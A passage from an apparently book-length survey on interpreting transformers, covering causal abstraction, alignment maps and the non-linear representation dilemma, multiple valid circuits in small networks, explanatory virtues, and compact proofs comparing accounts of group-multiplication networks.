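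Brown objects to this answer in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, arguing that these automata are too powerful to be a computational model in the usual sense because they can perform any computation in a single step. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) suggests that under theories like Chalmers's, it is still physically possible for one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

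It seems much easier to determine what a transformer computes than what a rock computes. A proposed algorithm has to match the transformer's outputs as well as its internal states, and researchers can run the transformer on any prompt and change any number inside it. Requiring the algorithm's causal structure to match the transformer's might therefore seem enough to settle which algorithm it runs.

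### A small network and a matching circuit

Geiger and colleagues make this demand precise with the idea of *causal abstraction*. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one of the rules and fixes its variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching effects:

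$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention $\omega(i)$. "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

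Their example comes from a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The correct answer is "yes" for two squares followed by two stars, and also for a square and a circle followed by a star and a moon. It is "no" for two squares followed by a star and a moon.

A simple circuit solves the task. It has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each of which is 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output, $C$, is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

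The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. If we write $r(z)$ for $\max(0, z)$, the first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = r(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = r(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = r(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = r(x_4 - x_3).$$

Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that $p$ is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes $r(p-q)$, $r(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

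$$y = r\big(r(p-q) + r(q-p) - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\big).$$

The output $y$ is 0 when both pairs match or neither does, and 0.01 when only one matches. To align the network with the circuit, we count $B_1$ as 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, $B_2$ as 1 when $h_3 = h_4$, and $C$ as 1 when $y$ is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), so the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The intervention sets $B_1$ to 0 in the circuit and $(h_1, h_2)$ to (1, 0) in the network.

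| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | $B_1$, $B_2$, $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| with the intervention | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both now answer "yes", although the input still calls for "no". $h_1$ and $h_2$ would have the values (1, 0) if the first pair were (1, 0), so this is activation patching with an explicit prediction from the circuit.

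The alignment covers only values that some input could produce. For example, suppose both pairs match and we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5. The two units are equal, so $B_1$ should be 1 and the answer should be "yes", but the network outputs 0.1, which means "no".

### Variables spread over several neurons

Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same task and could not find separate groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$. But when they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, they found the circuit.

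To see what a rotation can do, suppose two neurons hold the values 3 and 1, and the network uses their sum as one variable and their difference as another. No single neuron corresponds to either variable, but we can still change the sum from 4 to 6 without affecting the difference by raising both neurons' values by 1.

Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers assign some of these coordinates to a variable of the algorithm. They replace those coordinates with the values they take on another input, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm when its variable is swapped in the same way.

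Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system after some translation from a suitable class. Their second example shows how much the result depends on which translations are allowed. In this example, a circuit computes the final answer, $D_2$, from all four inputs in one step and copies it to the output. It also records in $D_1$ whether the first pair match, but never uses $D_1$. A reversible map turns this circuit into the original one by setting $B_1$ to $D_1$, and $B_2$ to 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and to 0 otherwise. The resulting values of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are correct for every input.

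The matching interventions are strange, though. To set $B_1$ to 0, we have to fix $D_1$ at 0 and also give $D_2$ a new rule, which ignores the first pair and outputs whether the second pair *differ*. Many people would deny that this circuit works by comparing two comparisons, and Geiger and colleagues agree that this intuition is strong.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task if researchers allow every reversible alignment map.

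| Assumption | Why Sutter and colleagues find it reasonable |
|---|---|
| One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | This is true of all finite strings of tokens |
| Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer | They prove it for transformers with random weights, with probability 1 and ignoring rounding |
| For every layer and every possible answer, some activations would lead to that answer | It can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
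| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network solves the task | There would be little point in looking for the algorithm otherwise |

The proof builds an alignment map that acts as a lookup table. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so it can encode an entire input, and the map makes each coordinate do so. Anyone who knows the coordinate for $B_1$ can then look up the input and compute $B_1$ from it, and the same is true of every other variable.

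That covers ordinary runs, but a swap usually produces a combination of codes that no single input produces, such as the code of one input in the coordinate for $B_1$ and the code of another in every other coordinate. The codes still determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap, so the map translates the combination back into unused activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them, so unused ones are always available.

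In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only passes on the answer. The same trick works on the adding program from the first section that uses $n(n+1)/2$ and so has no running total. If the program stores *n* as a decimal, changing *n* from 100 to about 100.00995 makes it return 5,051 instead of 5,050, as if someone had added 1 to a running total. Under a sufficiently contrived map, the two changes could count as the same intervention.

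"Any algorithm" in the theorem means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, since the network has to solve the task. For these algorithms, the theorem removes the difference that interventions were supposed to reveal between running an algorithm and being functionally equivalent to it.

### Perfect alignment with untrained models

An alignment map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, the next applied a linear map as expressive as a rotation, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

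They first tested a small feed-forward network that solved the task with two pairs almost perfectly, with each object represented by four numbers. With linear maps, the match to the circuit was much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With the complex map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with *random* weights.

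The other task was sentence completion. A prompt might say that Juana and Kristi found a mango and then continue "Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a complex map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, even though a model with random weights can't complete sentences. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, but the algorithm could also be aligned with them, less accurately.

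These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. They are possible because the researchers train the map to make the network give the algorithm's answers, so a powerful map can learn to supply an ability the network lacks.

For the largest model, they repeated the search at different stages of training. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps.

| Alignment map | Accuracy during training |
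|---|---|
| linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and roughly in step with the model's own performance |
| non-linear, one or two layers | perfect by late in training |
| non-linear, four layers | near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| non-linear, eight layers | near-perfect throughout, including with random weights |

Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the success of linear maps supports a linear encoding, but they say they can't justify this formally. Reading this table as showing that training moves the algorithm out of the map and into the network relies on a similar intuition.

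### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

The proof doesn't work for linear maps. A linear map on a layer with 16 neurons is determined by its outputs for 16 linearly independent vectors, so it can't also be adjusted to match an algorithm on thousands of other inputs. If a linear map still finds the algorithm's variables, most of that structure must come from the network.

Even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes achieved higher accuracy on it than the network did. Earlier studies had also sometimes found better-than-chance alignment in random models.

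The restriction also assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a network doesn't, a linear search will miss an algorithm that the network uses. Csordás and others found such a case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. A vector's direction encoded which symbol it stood for, and its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Vectors for the same symbol at two positions therefore lay along the same line, and no rotation can separate them.

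Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss what is there, but removing that restriction lets them find anything. A similar problem came up in an older debate about probes, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to read from the activations. That debate produced several ways to penalise complicated probes but no agreed solution.

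According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable that affects a pretrained large language model's behaviour and is stored non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension. This is weaker evidence against such variables than it may seem, because the language-model studies they list assumed from the start that linear maps would be enough.

### Generalisation and prediction

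Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it refutes their account. If explaining a system means being able to say how it would respond to interventions, even a contrived map completely explains the behaviour it covers, because it offers perfect control. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm under such a map, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

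Their reason is that we rarely want to explain just a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after more training. The tasks are open-ended too. Suppose a child can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child compares two comparisons. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we'll conclude that the explanation was wrong or too general.

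The lookup table in the proof would be useless here because it has no entry for a new input. An alignment map can extend to arrows only if it follows how the system handles unfamiliar objects. This gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps over others, even if they don't already believe in linearity. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

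Two results support them. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had learned something about the particular names rather than the order ABAB. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate the variables a language model used to judge whether a price lay between two limits. Locating these variables helped predict whether the model would still be right when the prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

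A map can fail the test on new inputs either because it was contrived or because the network doesn't generalise. The network that learned to add modulo 113 began by memorising its examples, and at that stage no map to an addition algorithm should have worked on new sums. Researchers therefore have to check the network's accuracy on the new inputs before concluding that the map was contrived.

The choice of new inputs also matters. A map might carry over to new names but not to new sentence structures, so the claim that a network runs an algorithm is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs it covers. Searle could say that this makes the claim relative to an observer after all. But observers choose only the inputs, and whether a map that worked on the old ones still works on the new ones is a fact about the network. Searle thought computational descriptions could never rest on facts of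 this kind.

### Many perfect circuits in one small network

Generalisation rules out contrived maps, but more than one explanation may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

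They began, as circuit researchers often do, by looking for a part of the network that computes XOR on its own. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and ran what remained, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each neuron's gate was consistent with those before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

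One neuron can have two interpretations that both fit everything it does. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1, or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network with interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found both, with 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. These searches used only groups of neurons and ranges of activation, not powerful alignment maps.

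As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but only up to about four gates.

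A network with two hidden layers of three neurons is far simpler than a language model. In a somewhat more realistic test, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They grant that the problem could disappear in large models, but think anyone who expects this should explain why.

Some of the multiplicity comes from the method. The neuron that adds up its inputs is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate, and describing it as holding a sum removes the need to choose between them. Deleting the rest of the network is also a weak test, because it shows only that a circuit can do the job. The intact network might rely on another circuit, or on several at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also measure what the excluded parts contribute. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit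 would be enough.

They leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a model might likewise accept any explanation that works. But someone who wants to know whether a model will behave well in a new situation has to be more careful, because two circuits that produce the same outputs on all the tested inputs may produce different outputs on others.

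### Consequences for circuits and for the other readings

For circuit accounts, the results mean that a successful test establishes one circuit without showing that it is the only one. How much this matters depends on how researchers found the circuit. The case for induction heads is fairly strong because attention heads are already separate parts of the architecture, so nobody had to learn an alignment map to find them, and because they also passed their test on random tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders are more open to doubt because they depend on a second trained network.

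The Bayesian reading depends heavily on which map from activations to beliefs is allowed. If every prompt produces different activations, as Sutter and colleagues prove for transformers with random weights, the activations of an untrained model already determine the correct belief about the source of the text. A powerful enough probe could extract the fractal of beliefs from that model. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found is still evidence for the Bayesian reading, because their probe was linear and worked on new data. The swaps by Balcells and colleagues are further evidence.

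Dherin and colleagues calculate each implicit weight update from the result it is supposed to produce, so these updates, which the network never performs, partly resemble the lookup table. Giunti and Garavaglia's translation into dynamic weights would pass any test of generalisation, but it would also pass with random weights, so generalisation is not enough to show that a network has *learned* the algorithm.

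Claims about what a model believes or wants also need a map from activations to propositions. If researchers can choose this map freely, they could build one that attributes almost any set of beliefs to a model and still fits its outputs. Chalmers's thought logs would then reflect the researchers' choice of map more than the model itself.

The disagreement between the learning and Bayesian readings is still substantive. On the earlier regression prompt, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 starts from a weight of 0 and reaches 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, as it approaches 2. A network that works this way should hold these estimates in successive layers, while a network that solves the equations directly need not hold 1.5 anywhere. Researchers could fit a linear map from the network's activations to the estimates on some prompts, then check whether it recovers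 the estimates on others. If they then replaced 1.5 with 3 in a network that runs gradient descent, the next estimate should be 2.5.

Both algorithms would pass this test in any network that met the theorem's assumptions if the maps were unrestricted, but either could fail if the map had to be linear and work on new prompts. If both passed the stricter test, the network would contain both sets of intermediate values, and researchers could disable each in turn to see which one the answer depends on.

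## Criteria for choosing between descriptions

Restricting the alignment maps rules out many descriptions of a network, but several can remain. Researchers have to choose between them only if the descriptions cannot all be true of the same network.

### Levels, and two pairs of readings

The best argument for letting descriptions coexist uses Marr's levels of analysis, which Ku and colleagues illustrate with bird flight. Aerodynamics describes the problem every flying bird has to solve. Flapping and soaring are different solutions, and muscles, bones and feathers carry them out. The physics of lift and the anatomy of a wing don't compete as explanations. Ku and colleagues treat Bayesian inference as a standard at the computational level, which is useful even if a model only roughly meets it. For example, GPT-4's probability judgements about logically related events systematically break the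 rules of probability, and this departure needs explaining at another level.

Bayesian and circuit descriptions of the same strategy can both be true, as with bigram inference, one of the strategies that Park and colleagues found in small transformers. The Bayesian description explains why the strategy's predictions are good, and the circuit description explains how attention heads could produce them.

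Retrieving a training task and fitting a new one can't both describe the same answer, since they gave different predictions (7.5 and 5.7) for the same regression prompt. Both methods are Bayesian and belong to the computational level, so descriptions that share these labels can still be incompatible.

Descriptions at different levels can conflict too. A single attention head can't make the alternating corrections that some versions of Mess3 require. This fact about the implementation refutes the claim that a one-head transformer updates its beliefs exactly.

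Assigning a description to a level is also hard. Ku and colleagues concede that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurry in neural networks, and they place induction heads at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, and treat a faithful account of a network's internal steps as algorithmic. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that without some interpretation, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially, with the embedding vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. People who disagree about a transformer therefore have to work out what each reading implies and check whether the implications conflict, because they can't settle the matter by first assigning each reading to a level.

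### The demand for a mapping

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver argued that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. Constrained belief updating meets this requirement in the networks trained on Mess3, where each term in the formula corresponds to an attention weight or a vector. A Bayesian account of GPT-4 based only on its answers doesn't meet it, because the account doesn't link its terms to parts of the network.

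Other philosophers think the demand is too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analysed a mathematical explanation that she says the mechanist framework can't accommodate. She classes it as a *minimal model* explanation, which shows why systems with different details behave alike by showing that the details don't matter. The Bayesian account of in-context learning is partly like this. It also covers the LSTMs that Xie and colleagues trained, which an explanation based on attention heads can't. Frances Egan argues that we can explain a system's ability before we know the mechanism, by naming the mathematical function the system computes and showing how computing it amounts to exercising that ability in the system's normal environment.

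The same dispute has reached linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the idea that a pattern can be real and explanatory without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism. They compare such patterns to beliefs. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief, yet beliefs are very useful for predicting what people do. Some of their critics answer that you can't infer the algorithm from matching behaviour. One points out that sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation.

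The example of sharks and dolphins suggests that the mapping requirement is right for claims about how a particular network produces an answer, but too strong for claims about why networks trained on a certain kind of text tend to produce that answer.

### Explanatory virtues

When two descriptions do compete, researchers need grounds for preferring one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such grounds from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them *explanatory virtues*, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones, for an explanation $E$, are:

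| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| accuracy | $P(\text{data already seen} \mid E)$ |
| fruitfulness | $P(\text{new data} \mid E)$ |
| co-explanation | $\log \dfrac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$ |
| simplicity | few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| being hard to vary | no small edit increases $\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$ |
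| lawfulness | appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time. For example, the text by either Ann or Ben mentions "autumn" twice. Each mention has a probability of 0.5 on its own, but the pair has a probability of 0.3125 because a single writer produced both. The co-explanation is ln(0.3125/0.25) = ln 1.25, or about 0.22. An account that treated the two mentions as independent would give the pair a probability of 0.25 and score zero.

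An explanation is easy to vary if its defenders can adjust it to fit whatever they find. A Bayesian reading is easy to vary if they choose its prior after seeing the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, because researchers can always add more features, and some features hardly affect what the model does. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

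### Six criteria applied to transformers

A description that would still hold for a transformer with random weights can't explain what training achieved. The account of modular addition as rotation passes this test because a network with random weights has no such circuit. Giunti and Garavaglia's account of the prompt as a source of weights is equally true of an untrained transformer, so it fails.

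The test can also show that a measurement is misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models', and automatic labelling rated the features about as interpretable. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random baselines.

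Interventions test whether the parts named in a description do what the description claims. The two-step account of how Claude works out the number of legs a spider has passed this test when researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model and the answer changed accordingly. An account based on an implicit weight update can't be tested this way because it doesn't identify a part to swap.

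A good description also predicts behaviour on inputs other than those used to construct it. The prediction that language models do better when the answer is common text held for ciphers as well as for counting. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The full-batch gradient descent description failed, but it was testable, because it made a definite prediction about reordered examples and LLaMA-7B's behaviour contradicted it. The count of dynamic parameters made no prediction about the persona prompt, so neither outcome could have counted against it.

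An explanation, unlike a copy, compresses what it describes. The rotation account covers all 12,769 possible additions modulo 113 with one formula and five frequencies. The huge vocabulary tables that Elhage and colleagues derived for an attention-only transformer do badly by this measure.

It is less obvious how to measure compression. A sparse autoencoder's description of an activation is simple in the sense that it uses few features. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with 20 features out of 16,384, and another needs only 19 but chooses them from 1,048,576. Naming a feature takes 14 bits in the smaller set and 20 bits in the larger one, so the descriptions take about 280 and 380 bits. The second description is simpler by feature count but longer in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of sparsity gives a principled way to choose the number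 of features and avoids splitting them needlessly.

Breadth matters because an explanation of one network may not apply to others. Earlier studies of modular addition had disagreed about the circuits that different networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reconciles them by describing a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share. The logit lens has less breadth, since it worked on GPT-2 but not on BLOOM. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit research is generally weak on breadth because it studies most circuits one at a time. They compare listing all the features in a model to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved.

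The last criterion is whether a description helps people change what a model does. The simulator view meets this criterion because it explains the effect of rewording the requests in the insecure-code experiments. The picture of tokens as particles drifting into clusters does not identify anything in GPT-3 that an engineer could adjust to correct a wrong answer.

### Where the virtues pull apart

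No description does best on every criterion. A printout of all the weights is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. The identities hold most widely, which is why they fail the random-weights test. A description can also be useful even if it is wrong about learning. For example, implicit weight updates offer a practical way to encode a prompt in a model's weights, whether or not the model learned anything from the prompt.

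Circuit researchers face a conflict of their own. They want a circuit $C$ that reproduces the behaviour of the model $M$ (faithfulness), and that still behaves like the model after they remove the same parts $K$ from both (completeness). If $F$ measures performance, completeness requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every choice of $K$. They also want every part of the circuit to matter in some such test (minimality). A backup head that takes over only when the main head is missing changes nothing in an ordinary run, but completeness requires including it, which makes the circuit larger and harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can't always satisfy all three conditions at once.

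### Representations against cosets

A dispute about small networks with a single hidden layer, which are simpler than any transformer, shows how a measurable criterion can help when interventions don't. Given two rearrangements of five cards, the network must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form the group $S_5$.

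Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each rearrangement $x$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. On their account, the network turns its inputs $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $z$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big),$$

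where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$ and the trace, tr, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With the simplest matrices, grids of 0s and 1s, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. It reaches 5 only if $z$ is exactly the combination of $x$ and $y$. The network uses more compact matrices, but the principle is the same.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and found a process of elimination. They noticed that neurons respond to *cosets*, which here are sets such as "every rearrangement that moves card 2 to position 5". A neuron for this set is inactive if the combined rearrangement belongs to the set. Otherwise, it lowers the score of every answer in the set. Together, the neurons lower the score of every answer except the right one.

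Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two mechanisms as inconsistent with each other, even though each seemed to be a valid explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported theirs, the coset method, with interventions. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, the results went in the same direction (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

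Wu and colleagues re-examined the weights and found a structure that both groups had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. In the simplest case for five cards, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that the pattern in a single neuron's input weights is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. The structure also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer type needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

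To compare the explanations, they turned them into *compact proofs*. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. The program proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the ideal network.
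3. Calculate the most by which the real network's margin could fall short of the ideal one.
4. Count the input pairs for which the ideal margin is larger than this possible shortfall.

If the ideal margin is 5 and the shortfall is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the program can only show that the shortfall is at most 6, it can't count that pair, even though the network may well answer correctly.

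Running all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so a proof is only interesting if it takes less work. In the new account, the score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. The margin is therefore the same for every pair, and a single run of the ideal network is enough to find it.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without any of the departures that Wu and colleagues had identified, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The program based on cosets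 guaranteed 0% for every network.

For about half the networks, a third account that combined observations from the representation and coset accounts did better than either. The representation account, by Chughtai and colleagues, did not explain how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

The guarantee of 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the coset program too pessimistic. They had more reason to perfect the program for their own account. Although a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a useless one may only show that nobody has found a good proof. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported.

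Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together (Jaburi worked on both papers). They admit that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

### The readings compared

The table scores each interpretation of the transformer on the six criteria. "Yes" always counts in an interpretation's favour, and "unclear" means that the evidence is missing or too mixed to support an answer. The scores are judgements, and a defender of almost any interpretation could dispute one of them.

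| Reading | Fails for random weights | Interventions work as predicted | Predicts new inputs | Compresses | Holds widely | Helps change behaviour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| features and circuits | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | swaps and removals work, but most of any large model remains unexplained |
| weights supplied by the prompt | no | no | no | no | yes | no | true of every transformer, whatever it has learned |
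| gradient descent on the examples | yes | unclear | partly | yes | no | unclear | matches small networks trained on regression, but not language models |
| implicit weight updates | no | no | no | no | yes | partly | exact, but calculated from the result they have to reproduce |
| updating beliefs | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | unclear | strong evidence where the source of the text is known, little for ordinary English |
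| gradual refinement | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | unclear | later layers often adjust a guess, but sometimes compute new results |
| retrieval from a memory | partly | unclear | unclear | partly | partly | no | one attention step always fits the formula, but only some heads retrieve single items |
| tokens as moving particles | no | no | unclear | yes | no | no | the main theorem leaves out feed-forward modules and the causal mask |
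| stochastic parrot | yes | no | no | partly | partly | no | fits memorised answers, but not the Othello network's record of the board |
| simulator of characters | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes | explains the insecure-code results, but almost any behaviour fits some character |
| understanding | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | depends on a theory of understanding as well as on experiments |
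| beliefs and goals | yes | partly | unclear | yes | unclear | partly | no agreed rule turns activations into propositions |
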